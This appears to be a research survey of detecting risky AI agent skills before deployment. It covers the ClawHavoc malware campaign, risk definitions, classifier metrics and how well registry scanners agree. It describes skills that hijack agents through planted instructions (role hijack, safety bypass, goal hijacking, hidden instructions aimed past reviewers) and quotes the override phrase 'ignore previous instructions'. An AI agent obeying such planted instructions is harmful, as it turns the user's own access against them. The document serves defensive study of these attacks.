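# Classifying risky AI agent skills from pre-deployment descriptions, documentation and code

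## Agent skills and what a registry knows about them at upload

An agent skill is a small package that an AI agent uses to learn how to do one kind of task, such as filing invoices by a company's procedure or using a programming library correctly. An AI agent is a language model connected to a computer, so it can open files, run commands and call other services as well as answer questions. Anyone can write a skill, and many users get theirs from a registry, a public site where strangers publish them. Some of these skills steal passwords or have careless security flaws. Classifying a skill before deployment means using what its author submits (a description, documentation and sometimes code) to judge whether it is risky before any agent has run it.

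The AI company Anthropic launched skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. On 22 October 2026 it donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), authors had by then published 1 million skills, users had installed them nearly 280 million times, and more than 70 agent platforms, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, could load them.

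### The parts of a skill

A skill is a folder. It must contain one file, SKILL.md, and may also contain scripts, templates, data and further documents. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, illustrate the format with a harmless skill for PDF files. A simplified version looks like this:

```
---
name: pdf-processing
description: Extract text and tables from PDF files. Use for any task that involves a PDF.
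---
To process a PDF, run the bundled script extract.py on it
and save the result in the output folder.
To merge several files, run merge.py on the list instead.
```

The header, between the dashes, must include a name and a description. The instructions below it are in ordinary language and have no fixed structure. The two scripts, extract.py and merge.py, are short programs in the same folder.

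An agent loads all this in stages so that a large collection of skills does not fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can attend to at once. At startup, the agent software copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing text that the model reads before any request. When a user asks for the tables in a PDF report, for example, the model compares the request with those descriptions and opens the SKILL.md of the skill that fits. It reads further documents only if the instructions refer to them. The agent runs scripts and sees their output, but their source code never enters its context window. A reviewer who opens the folder at upload can therefore read code that the agent will run without reading.

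Users choose a skill by its description, and the model uses the description to decide when to load the rest of the skill. The skill's author can write anything there, and the format does not check that the instructions stay within the stated purpose. The header may also list the tools the skill is allowed to use, but the standard does not require agent software to apply the list. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, applies it, while Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents does not read it.

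This matters because a skill acts through the agent, with whatever access the agent has. On a user's own machine, that can include private files, saved credentials and the command line. Li and colleagues describe the problem using two sets of actions. *A* is everything the agent can do, and *D* is the smaller set that the skill declares. The user approves *D* but in fact grants *A*, so the skill can also take actions it never declared. For the PDF skill, *D* is reading PDFs and writing out their contents, while *A* may include reading the user's login keys and sending them to a stranger. The approval also persists across sessions, and the user is not asked again.

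In December 2025, researchers at the security firm Cato Networks demonstrated a skill that was presented as a GIF converter but whose script downloaded and ran ransomware. The ransomware encrypted the user's files while the agent received normal-looking output. What such a skill can access depends on where it runs. The same SKILL.md may run in an isolated environment on one platform and with the user's full privileges on another, and its author does not have to state what access it needs when uploading it.

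### The registries and the ClawHavoc campaign

Researchers have studied ClawHub more than any other registry. It serves OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines and that became very popular at the start of 2026. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) collected 26,502 skills from ClawHub up to 18 March 2026. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) counted 67,453 skills with a registry verdict on 31 May, so the collection had more than doubled in under eleven weeks. (Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation, and several co-authors work for the chip maker NVIDIA.) Skills.sh is another large public catalogue. The security company ESET (2026) analysed 900,000 skills across several popular repositories between March and May.

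ClawHub was much smaller when its first large malware campaign was discovered. The firm Koi Security began auditing the registry in late January 2026 and on 1 February disclosed a coordinated operation, ClawHavoc. Koi had examined 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Koc and colleagues recount that it later raised the number to 824 as the marketplace grew. Another firm, Antiy, extended the analysis and by 5 February had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had contributed 677. The two firms counted separately, so their totals do not form a single series.

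The attackers behind the campaign needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old to publish on ClawHub. They chose names close to those of popular skills and inflated download counts and ratings, which pushed their versions above the genuine ones. Users who installed these versions received macOS and Windows programs that collected API keys, browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the SSH keys that give access to remote machines.

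Some of these skills can be hard to detect at upload because the malware isn't in the package. *From Automation to Infection*, published by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal on 2 February 2026, describes a ClawHub publisher whose 314 skills were all malicious. One posed as a Yahoo Finance tool. The package contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it. Its SKILL.md told users that they first had to download and run a program from an outside address, and that program was the malware. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* likewise classes some of the samples as phishing text with links rather than malicious code in the traditional sense.

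Later counts suggest that this was not limited to one campaign. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted to the service and classes 6,637 as malicious. Of those, 62% contained no malicious code, and the payload was plain-language instructions in the documentation. A detector that reads only scripts would miss these roughly 4,100 skills.

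Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious vary widely. VirusTotal's figures give 18.5%. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (2026) reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills from the major marketplaces early in the year, or 1.9%. ESET found 25,000 suspicious skills and a little over 3,000 malicious ones among its 900,000, which puts the malicious share at about 0.3%. These analysts studied different collections and used different criteria, and people may well send a file to VirusTotal because they already distrust it. The lower figures are probably closer to what a registry normally receives, though none of the three is conclusive. Even a small share of malicious skills can do a great deal of harm. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that a single campaign on Skills.sh in July 2026, in which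 attackers cloned skills and added malicious code later, reached 1.7 million downloads.

Vetting was already a problem for earlier registries of third-party extensions. A study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa found weak vetting, arbitrary names and incomplete disclosure of permissions. It also found that developers could change a skill's behaviour on their own servers after approval. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 until April 2024, had stronger protection. Each plugin had a formal list of the operations it could perform, its code ran on the provider's servers rather than the user's machine, and OpenAI reviewed it before publication. Agent skills have no such binding list and often run locally. Li and colleagues write that the major marketplaces require no security review, although Koc and colleagues report that by May 2026 ClawHub automatically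 checked each skill before adding it to the catalogue.

### What exists at upload and what comes later

A check of that kind has to rely on what the skill's author has just submitted. Hu and colleagues define the task as predicting whether a skill is risky from the information available at submission. Their records of ClawHub skills show what this information includes and leaves out.

| Information | What it holds | Available at upload? |
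|---|---|---|
| Name, summary and tags | The author's short account of the skill | Yes |
| Changelog | The author's notes on what changed in this version | Yes |
| Documentation | SKILL.md and any further documents | Yes |
| File paths and folder structure | Which files the package contains, and where | Yes |
| Code | Bundled scripts, if there are any | Yes |
| Downloads, installations and stars | How many people use or like the skill | No |
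| Comments and reports | What users write or complain about | No |
| Runtime traces | What an agent did when it ran the skill | No |

A registry does not store these records by date, so anyone building a classifier from them has to check item by item which ones existed at upload. In the ClawHub data of Hu and colleagues, the content fields include public comments as well as the skill's documentation and files, and the metadata fields include usage statistics as well as the summary. A classifier trained on all the fields in either group would learn partly from events after upload, and its test results would overstate its performance on new uploads. Scan results and moderation decisions need even more care because they arise after submission and are also the source of the risk labels. A classifier that received them as input would be given the information it is supposed to predict.

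In Koc and colleagues' snapshot, 19.65% of skills included at least one file in addition to SKILL.md, and 10.06% included code. For roughly nine in ten skills, there is therefore little to judge beyond the written instructions and the author's short description.

Information that arrives after upload is useful, but it comes slowly and some of it is easy to fake. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub added a button for reporting suspicious skills only after the discoveries of early 2026. Even with the button, someone has to come across a skill and suspect it before reporting it. Download counts do little to distinguish most skills, since Hu and colleagues found that the majority had between 30 and 60 downloads and fewer than a tenth had passed 1,000. High ratings can be faked, as they were in ClawHavoc. Runtime traces are stronger evidence, but someone must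 run the skill to get them, and each run covers only one request. A skill may behave well when an agent converts a PDF and badly when another user asks for something else.

### How to measure a detector

Suppose a registry receives 1,000 skills, of which 50 are risky and 950 harmless. A classifier gives each skill a score between 0 and 1, and the registry flags every skill that scores at or above a chosen threshold. The table shows what might happen at three thresholds. All the numbers are hypothetical.

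| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky skills flagged | 25 | 40 | 47 |
| Risky skills missed | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 19 | 95 | 285 |
| Harmless skills passed | 931 | 855 | 665 |
| Recall | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Precision | 57% | 30% | 14% |
| Accuracy | 95.6% | 89.5% | 71.2% |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
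| Macro-F1 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

Recall is the share of risky skills that the detector flags. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are risky, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Most flags are wrong despite the 10% false-positive rate because harmless skills are so much more common than risky ones.

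Precision therefore depends on the share of skills that are risky, even when the detector stays the same. If 500 of the 1,000 skills were risky, the same recall and false-positive rate would give 400 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, and precision would rise to 89%. This matters for any published precision figure, because researchers often test on collections that are half risky and half harmless, as Hu and colleagues did.

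Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, and it can flatter a useless detector. One that never flagged anything would be right about 950 of these 1,000 skills and score 95%. F1 guards against this by combining precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean is low if either precision or recall is low. At the 0.5 threshold it is 0.43. The same calculation with harmless skills as the class to find gives 0.94, and macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.69. It weights both classes equally, regardless of how many skills each contains. The detector that never flags anything has a macro-F1 of only 0.49, about half its accuracy.

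Unlike these measures, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The three columns of the table give three points on such a curve, and joining them with straight lines to each other and to the plot's bottom-left and top-right corners gives an area of about 0.91. AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen risky skill gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC compares risky skills with harmless ones in pairs, it does not depend on how common either kind is, so a registry cannot infer from a high value how many of its flags will be false alarms.

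## What counts as a risky skill

Calculating recall or precision requires first deciding which skills count as risky. Researchers have used the word for at least four kinds of skill: malicious ones, which were built to do harm; vulnerable ones, which have security flaws; high-authority ones, which could do a lot of damage but may be legitimate; and policy-violating ones, which openly offer something a registry forbids. A skill can belong to several of these categories.

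### Four kinds of risk

A skill is malicious if its author built it to harm the user or someone else. The package does not record the author's intent, so a reviewer has to infer it from behaviour that benefits an attacker and that the advertised task does not need, such as a GIF converter uploading saved passwords. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which merges labelled skills from many earlier collections, labels a skill malicious only where the original source supports a finding of intentional malicious or unauthorised behaviour.

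A skill is vulnerable if it has a flaw that would let a third party make it do something neither its author nor its user wanted, whether or not the author knows about the flaw. For example, a skill might insert the title of a web page into a shell command without checking it, so that anyone who controls the page can run commands on the user's machine. Counts of risky skills depend heavily on whether they include vulnerable ones. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a scan of 31,132 skills in which roughly one in four had a vulnerability pattern and one in twenty showed likely malicious intent.

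A skill has high authority if an agent following it could do serious damage, even when the author is honest and the code has no flaws. To judge this, the reviewer asks what the worst outcome would be if the agent made a mistake or an attacker took control of it. A payroll skill has high authority because it has to be able to move money to do its job.

A skill is policy-violating if its advertised function breaks the registry's rules, so a reviewer can identify it by comparing the two, without looking for anything hidden. In *HARMFULSKILLBENCH*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues study a closely related group they call harmful skills, which people may misuse for cyber attacks, fraud, privacy violations or sexual content. Such a skill may do exactly what the person who installed it wanted and harm someone else. Some also have legitimate uses. For example, professionals use offensive security tools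 to test their own systems. These tools made up about a third of the listings in which Pandey and colleagues found any sign of a threat, and they write that whether a marketplace should host them is a policy question.

### Three cases from ClawHub

Koc and colleagues describe several published skills that count as risky under some of these notions but not others. They compare ClawHub's verdict on each (clean, suspicious or malicious) with the results of other tools, including SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for risks in a skill's instructions and declared capabilities.

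The skill scald/granola copies a user's meeting notes to local files. It acts as the logged-in user by using the session token that the user's desktop app already holds. The skill discloses this, and ClawHub's verdict was clean, but SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100. The two results are compatible because the skill has high authority over private notes and a login token, but there is no evidence of malice, a flaw or a broken rule.

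A known OpenClaw maintainer published gumadeiras/roku, a skill that controls Roku television devices as advertised. It also accepts commands through the messaging service Telegram and through a local connection between programs. The documentation does not properly disclose these routes, and they lack clear access control. ClawHub marked the skill suspicious, and it counts as vulnerable under the tests above. A classifier that relied on the author's reputation would probably have passed it.

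The third skill, pkiv/browse, automates a web browser. It openly promotes getting past CAPTCHAs and other bot detection, using disguised browsers and proxies that route traffic through home internet connections. ClawHub labeled it malicious, although it need not harm the person who installs it. Koc and colleagues compare it to a potentially unwanted application, a category that Microsoft keeps separate from malware while still treating evasion software as a policy matter. Under the definitions used here, it is policy-violating. ClawHub's malicious label therefore covers skills with an openly stated purpose as well as those that deceive their users.

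The suspicious label is broader still. It means a skill should be reviewed before anyone trusts it, for reasons such as unclear disclosure, excessive authority, risky default settings or disagreement between scanners. On 31 May, 25,504 ClawHub skills (37.8%) were labelled suspicious and only 206 (0.3%) malicious. A clean verdict does not mean low authority, since 32.7% of clean skills had a SkillSpector advisory.

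### Harm in code, in instructions or in both

A skill's harmful part can be in its code, in its instructions or split between them. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026) uses this division to organise a large test set of malicious skills. In a code injection, the harmful code is in a script or in a code block inside SKILL.md. One example is a calculator skill whose script connects to an attacker's server and gives the attacker a command line. The script's code is almost identical to that of an older malicious Python package.

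In a prompt injection, SKILL.md contains instructions for the agent to do something harmful, and the scripts can be harmless. A mixed attack needs both parts. For example, SKILL.md might contain an instruction to download a settings file, which a bundled script then loads to run a command stored in it. Each part appears to be ordinary configuration on its own, so the attack is visible only to someone who traces the file from the instruction to the script.

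Guo and colleagues list 15 malicious behaviours, which fall into six rough groups:

| What the attack does | Behaviours | Where it can sit |
|---|---|---|
| Takes data | Data exfiltration (sending files out), credential theft | Code, instructions or both |
| Runs an attacker's programs | Remote code execution, malware delivery, reverse shell (a command line for the attacker) | Code, instructions or both |
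| Keeps or extends access | Persistence (surviving a restart), privilege escalation | Code, instructions or both |
| Damages or exploits the machine | Ransomware, resource abuse such as cryptocurrency mining | Code, instructions or both |
| Changes the agent's identity or rules | Role hijack, safety bypass, instruction override | Instructions only |
| Changes what the agent pursues, reveals or reports | Goal hijacking, system prompt leak, content manipulation | Instructions only |

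The last two groups have no counterpart in ordinary malware because they target the agent's reasoning. They are rare so far. Of 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from ClawHub, 609 delivered malware and only 12 fell into these two groups. Two accounts published 81% of the 703, so the proportions mostly reflect a few campaigns and could change quickly.

Instruction attacks are difficult to recognise because harmless skills also set the agent's role, style of answering and goals. One malicious skill, autonomous-mobile-builder, begins with a mandatory policy that forbids the agent to explain itself and requires it to use only the command line. A harmless skill for building apps might also include instructions to keep answers short and prefer the command line. Similarly, the same instruction to recommend one supplier's products first may be a legitimate rule in a company's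 purchasing skill but is content manipulation in a skill advertised as a neutral product comparison.

Even a phrase well known from attacks does not prove that a skill is malicious, since a skill that teaches an agent to recognise attacks might well quote it. The ClawHub skill oliveskin/agent-tinman contained the words "ignore previous instructions" and also triggered a VirusTotal detection, but the registry kept it labelled "suspicious" until a person could review it.

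### Comparing purpose, authority and disclosure

These examples suggest that almost any action an attacker wants from an agent also has a legitimate use, so finding the action in a skill does not settle whether the skill is risky. That depends on whether the advertised task needs the action and whether the author has told the user about it. Koc and colleagues accordingly treat trust as a relation between a skill's declared purpose, the authority it requests and the setting in which the agent runs it. Guo and colleagues tested detectors and reached nearly the same view, that a dependency or a response policy is benign or malicious only relative to the advertised task.

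ClawHub's figures offer some support. SkillSpector flagged possible data exfiltration in 1,196 clean skills (2.9%) and 996 suspicious ones (3.9%). The rates are close, presumably because many useful skills send data out of the machine openly, such as an email summariser that posts to a channel chosen by the user. Warnings of dangerous code execution separate the two groups much better, appearing in 0.7% of clean skills and 5.2% of suspicious ones. But ClawHub's automated review receives SkillSpector's results before it classifies a skill, so this is not an independent check.

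*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) shows how a mismatch can arise without any bad code. Its classroom exercises use three skills that have harmless scripts but risky instructions or settings. One is described as reducing confirmation requests during routine file cleanup. Its script only looks for maintenance files and prints a suggested workflow, but its instructions tell the agent to treat related follow-up actions as already approved, and a setting lets the agent act without asking. The agent decides which actions are related. Another skill saves assignment reminders by adding them to its own SKILL.md, where the agent may later read them as instructions.

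Both skills would be acceptable after small changes. The first could list the actions it may take without asking, and the second could save its reminders in a separate file. Wen and colleagues therefore let students choose between approving a skill, requiring changes and rejecting it.

Whether a skill is risky can also depend on the user's request. In *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) collected 263 risky skills from public marketplaces. They judged that agents should always refuse 139 of them, while the other 124 could be safe if the user had explicitly authorised a limited action. Across 15 combinations of agent software and language model, agents took unsafe actions in an average of 22.0% of cases with the first group and 35.6% with the second. A classifier at upload has less information than these agents had because no user has made a request yet, so it can predict that a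 skill would be unsafe without permission but can't determine whether a user will give it.

The relational view has two other weaknesses. First, a vague enough statement of purpose, such as managing the user's whole computer, would justify nearly anything. Second, a registry may object to a skill even when its parts match, as ClawHub did with pkiv/browse, whose purpose, methods and disclosure are all consistent. Comparing a skill's parts with each other can expose a problem like the one in gumadeiras/roku, but identifying a policy violation requires rules from outside the package.

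The other weakness is that skill authors rarely state what authority a skill needs. Pandey and colleagues could read the headers of 6,061 skills, and only 770 listed any tools. Of those, 457 left out something the package could do. The format also has no machine-checkable way to list access to credentials. Even where Claude Code applies the list, it only skips confirmation for the listed tools, and the agent can still call the others. A reviewer comparing a skill's purpose with its authority usually has to work out the authority from the package.

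### Profiling capabilities without judging intent

Pandey and colleagues propose that registries measure this authority separately and leave intent out of it. They examined 6,309 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, SkillsMP, between 28 July and 25 August 2026. For each skill they recorded three things:

- The attack surface is the list of things the package gives evidence of being able to do, such as running shell commands, reading files or using credentials.
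- Risk is the severity of the resulting exposure on a scale from 0 to 10. It also takes into account factors that extend a skill's reach, such as autonomy and memory.
- Threat is evidence of malicious intent, scored from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.50 makes a skill suspicious and a score of at least 0.70 makes it malicious.

A language model inferred the capabilities by reading the whole package, so a registry could do the same at upload. The exposure and threat scores are separate by design, and the study crosses them as follows:

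| Threat verdict | Low exposure | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3,658 | 1,007 | 745 | 561 |
| Suspicious | 0 | 23 | 75 | 34 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | 52 | 154 |

Among skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 were benign and 315 were suspicious or malicious. A review based only on intent would pass about four-fifths of these skills.

Some of those 1,306 might be malicious skills that the scanner missed. Reviewers read in full 140 randomly chosen skills labelled benign and found no missed threats, which puts the miss rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. At that rate, up to about 125 of all 5,971 skills labelled benign could be threats. Even if all of them were at high or critical exposure, more than nine in ten of the 1,306 would be correctly labelled, so missed malware cannot explain most of the gap.

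Other limits are more serious. Metano Labs, where several of the authors work, built and runs the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated it. When the team rescanned 89 skills, the verdict was the same only 84% of the time. The sample also leaves out the most popular skills and those that hardly anyone uses, so its percentages do not describe a whole marketplace.

Capability profiling is most convincing as a supplement to the relational argument, which lacks an account of what a skill could do. Given that account, a reviewer can ask whether the skill's purpose requires those capabilities. A list of capabilities alone is a poor way to identify risky skills, because half the skills in the study showed evidence of being able to run shell commands, and a shell gives access to most other capabilities. Combinations of capabilities are more selective. In the study, 397 skills had both credential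 access and outgoing network access, and 628 combined private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. These groups are small enough to read by hand, but the study does not show how many of the skills in them would be a problem.

### Four levels of severity

A single severity scale is simpler for a registry to use. In *Agent Skills*, Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026) applied one to 40,285 skills collected from Skills.sh by 5 February. They asked a language model to assign each skill one of four levels from its name, description and SKILL.md, based on the worst possible outcome if someone misused or hijacked the skill or the model made a mistake.

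| Level | What the skill can do | Examples | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, safe | Read public or non-sensitive data | Look up the weather, give advice on coding style | 54% |
| L1, privacy risk | Read private data without changing anything | Read emails or a calendar | 5% |
| L2, moderate risk | Make limited changes that are generally reversible | Add a calendar event, write to a specific file | 30% |
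| L3, critical risk | Move money, destroy data, change logins or run arbitrary commands | Transfer funds, delete a database table | 9% |

The scale is ordered, so a registry could let L0 skills through and examine L3 skills more closely. However, it mostly measures authority, so it does not distinguish an ordinary business tool from a tool for breaking into computers. The published L3 examples include a payroll skill as well as skills for gaining administrator access and extracting credentials.

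A harmful skill could also score low. For example, a skill that quietly slants a product comparison needs access only to public web pages, so its operations fit L0. Pandey and colleagues found no suspicious or malicious skills at low exposure. This suggests such attacks are uncommon, but the study's scanner could have missed them.

It is unclear how consistently different auditors would apply the levels. Ling and colleagues instructed their model to put shell commands at L3, yet they report only 9% of skills at that level, while Pandey and colleagues found evidence of shell access in half of theirs. The two teams studied different marketplaces, and Ling's model did not read the bundled scripts, but the difference is so large that the auditors probably also classified similar skills differently.

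### What a classifier has to predict

Each definition gives a classifier a different task. To find malicious skills, it has to predict intent from the package. To find vulnerable skills, it has to predict whether an outsider could exploit a flaw, which often means following data through the code. The task also depends on which files the classifier can read. For example, *SkillScreen* (2026) scores only a skill's Markdown text for attacks expressed there, and leaves behaviour that exists only in bundled code to other tools.

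A classifier that predicts authority outputs a list of capabilities or a severity level. The information available at upload suits this task fairly well, since the classifier doesn't have to guess at motives. For policy violations, an honest description may be enough, but the correct labels change whenever the registry changes its rules. Under the relational view, the classifier must judge whether the skill's contents fit its stated purpose, which it cannot do from the description or the code alone.

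Researchers often reduce all this to a binary label, risky or not risky, as Hu and colleagues did. On ClawHub's May figures, merging the suspicious and malicious verdicts would give 25,710 risky skills, of which 206 (0.8%) had a malicious verdict. Recall on the merged label would barely measure a classifier's ability to find malware, because a classifier that flagged every suspicious skill and missed all 206 malicious ones would still reach 99.2%.

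Failing to separate authority from malice can also produce more flags than a registry could act on. Of the ClawHub skills analyzed in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), SkillSpector reported high-risk findings for more than half and advised users not to install up to 45.8%. Many of those skills may deserve a warning about what they can access, but it would make little sense to treat them all like password stealers.

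A binary label also has no category for uncertain cases. MaliciousSkillBench started from 182,699 records and labelled 8,779 malicious, 1,451 vulnerable and 139 harmful or dual-use. It labelled another 29,840 uncertain because the available signals did not justify a stronger label. Training a binary classifier means labelling those uncertain records risky, labelling them harmless or dropping them, and the choice changes what the classifier learns.

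More categories help only if a skill can belong to several of them. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) examined 317 malicious skills from MalSkillBench and found that they commonly used several mechanisms and had several targets. In one case, a scanner classified three findings as data exfiltration, although one concerned the skill's trigger conditions, one its privileges and one code execution.

Koc and colleagues suggest that human reviewers record such properties separately, including a skill's declared purpose, its privileges, where it sends data and how it handles secrets. The registry would then derive its verdict from these records. They present this as a possibility for a later version of their dataset. The 2026 version has one automated verdict per skill.

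## Where risk labels come from and how reliable they are

A risk label can mean, from weakest evidence to strongest, that one scanner flagged the skill, that a registry's automated review gave a verdict on it, that people read and judged it, or that researchers ran it and saw it misbehave. Automated verdicts are easy to produce, so ClawHub has one for nearly every skill, and its May 2026 snapshot holds 67,453 of them. Stronger evidence is much scarcer. A study that ran suspicious skills from two other registries confirmed 157 as malicious.

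### One scanner's flag

A scanner flags a skill when part of the package matches one of its rules, or when a language model inside the scanner classifies something in the package as risky. The matching part may be harmless. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined false alarms from Cisco's Skill Scanner. The scanner reported code injection when a script used re.compile(), a routine Python function for preparing a text search. It also reported made-up passwords in test files as leaked ones.

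*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested the same scanner on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. The scanner flagged 73 of the malicious skills but also 33 of the benign ones. With a small language model added, it flagged 40 of the benign ones. If one skill in a hundred were malicious and the scanner without the language model had the same error rates, fewer than 2% of the skills it flagged would be malicious.

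Labels also depend on which scanner produces them. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one.

### How ClawHub reaches a verdict

ClawHub tries to improve on single flags by having a language model weigh the results of several scanners. OpenClaw described this process, called ClawScan, when it announced its collaboration with NVIDIA. Three scanners examine each new version of a skill:

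- VirusTotal checks the package for known malware. ClawHub packs the files into one archive and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any file changes. If VirusTotal has no analysis for that hash, ClawHub uploads the archive for a fresh scan.
- ClawHub's static analysis searches the text and code for fixed patterns, such as dangerous commands, access to credentials and installation from untrusted sources.
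- SkillSpector combines fixed checks with a language model's analysis. It looks for hidden instructions, excessive capabilities and mismatches between what a skill claims and what it does.

An OpenAI Codex agent then receives all three results, along with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history. It gives the skill a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious and writes a summary for users called a Skill Card. SkillSpector's warnings can't block a skill by themselves. ClawHub states on its scan pages that ClawScan does not execute the skill.

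The registry page for ClawHub's *Claw Secure Auditor* (2026) includes an example of a verdict, in a record from 4 March. The skill was documented as running VirusTotal checks and needing an API key, but its code only searched local files for patterns and excluded the skill itself from the search. The language model GPT-5-mini classified the skill as suspicious with high confidence, and its output advised users to ask the author about the mismatch.

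By the end of May, the larger GPT-5.5 had produced 99.6% of the verdicts in ClawHub's published data. The set of scanners has changed as well. A July configuration in the documentation for OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), which is meant to match the one in production, lists SkillSpector and static analysis but not VirusTotal. By November ClawHub was also running Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. Anyone who compares ClawHub labels from different months is therefore partly comparing different models and scanners.

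### How often the scanners agree

Koc and colleagues published the verdicts of 31 May together with the results of the three scanners. They call the verdicts silver labels, meaning labels from an automated tool rather than ones confirmed by people. People had independently verified some of the malicious skills, but the dataset leaves out those human labels. The table shows how often each scanner flagged the skills in each verdict group. A flag means the scanner rated the skill suspicious or malicious. An outdated, failed or missing scan counts as no flag.

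| ClawHub verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flag | Static analysis flag | SkillSpector flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 (61.9%) | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 (37.8%) | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 (0.3%) | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

The scanners overlapped very little, though Koc and colleagues had expected them to flag many of the same skills. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the whole collection.

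The Jaccard overlap between two scanners is the number of skills that both flagged divided by the number that at least one flagged. It equals 1 when both flagged exactly the same skills. VirusTotal and SkillSpector both flagged 3,286 skills, and at least one of them flagged 34,795, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.094.

Jaccard overlap ignores the skills that both scanners passed, and it doesn't account for coincidence. Cohen's kappa does both:

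κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of skills on which the two scanners gave the same result, whether a flag or a pass. Chance agreement is the share on which they would match if each flagged as many skills as it really did but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. VirusTotal and SkillSpector gave the same result for 53.3% of skills, against 51.1% expected by chance:

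κ = (0.533 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.045

| Pair | Skills both flagged | Jaccard overlap | Highest possible Jaccard overlap | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 0.065 | 0.849 | 0.054 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 0.094 | 0.159 | 0.045 |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 0.104 | 0.135 | 0.082 |

The fourth column, which is calculated from the number of skills each scanner flagged, helps explain the low values. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and static analysis only 4,434. Even if SkillSpector had flagged all 4,434, the Jaccard overlap would have been 0.135. It actually flagged 79% of them, compared with 49% of all skills in the registry.

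The 81.9% figure also mostly reflects SkillSpector's high flagging rate. SkillSpector flags about half of all skills, and it accounted for 26,527 of the 29,153 skills flagged by only one scanner. VirusTotal and static analysis disagree more clearly. They flagged similar numbers of skills, but only 586 skills were flagged by both, compared with about 343 expected by chance.

### Why the scanners disagree

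Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners inspect different things. In their account, VirusTotal finds known malware in bundled files, static analysis finds dangerous code patterns, and SkillSpector finds excessive authority and poor disclosure. The verdicts seem to fit this account, as SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of suspicious skills but only 6.8% of malicious ones, while VirusTotal flagged 12.7% of suspicious skills and 72.8% of malicious ones. Koc and colleagues argue that registries need several layers of checks, because a registry that relied on one scanner would accept everything that scanner can't detect.

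This is plausible, but the reversal between suspicious and malicious skills is weaker evidence than it looks. The model receives the scanners' results before it issues a verdict, and ClawHub treats SkillSpector's findings as advisory. If the model simply labeled skills "malicious" when VirusTotal reported malware and "suspicious" when SkillSpector raised a warning, the table would show much the same reversal, even if both scanners were often wrong.

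Missing scans could also explain part of it. SkillSpector raised no issues for 192 of the 206 malicious skills, but the published totals do not show how many of the 192 it had scanned. It had no usable result for 1,247 skills in the collection, so all 192 could be among them. If a scan failed or never ran, the absence of a flag is not evidence of what SkillSpector can detect. The released data include a status for each scan, so this would be easy to check.

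Descriptions of VirusTotal and SkillSpector also indicate that both can examine a skill's instructions as well as its code, so their roles overlap. When OpenClaw announced its partnership with VirusTotal, it said the service includes Code Insight, which uses Google's Gemini model to analyse the whole package, starting from SKILL.md. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* describes SkillSpector's language-model analysers, which inspect each file.

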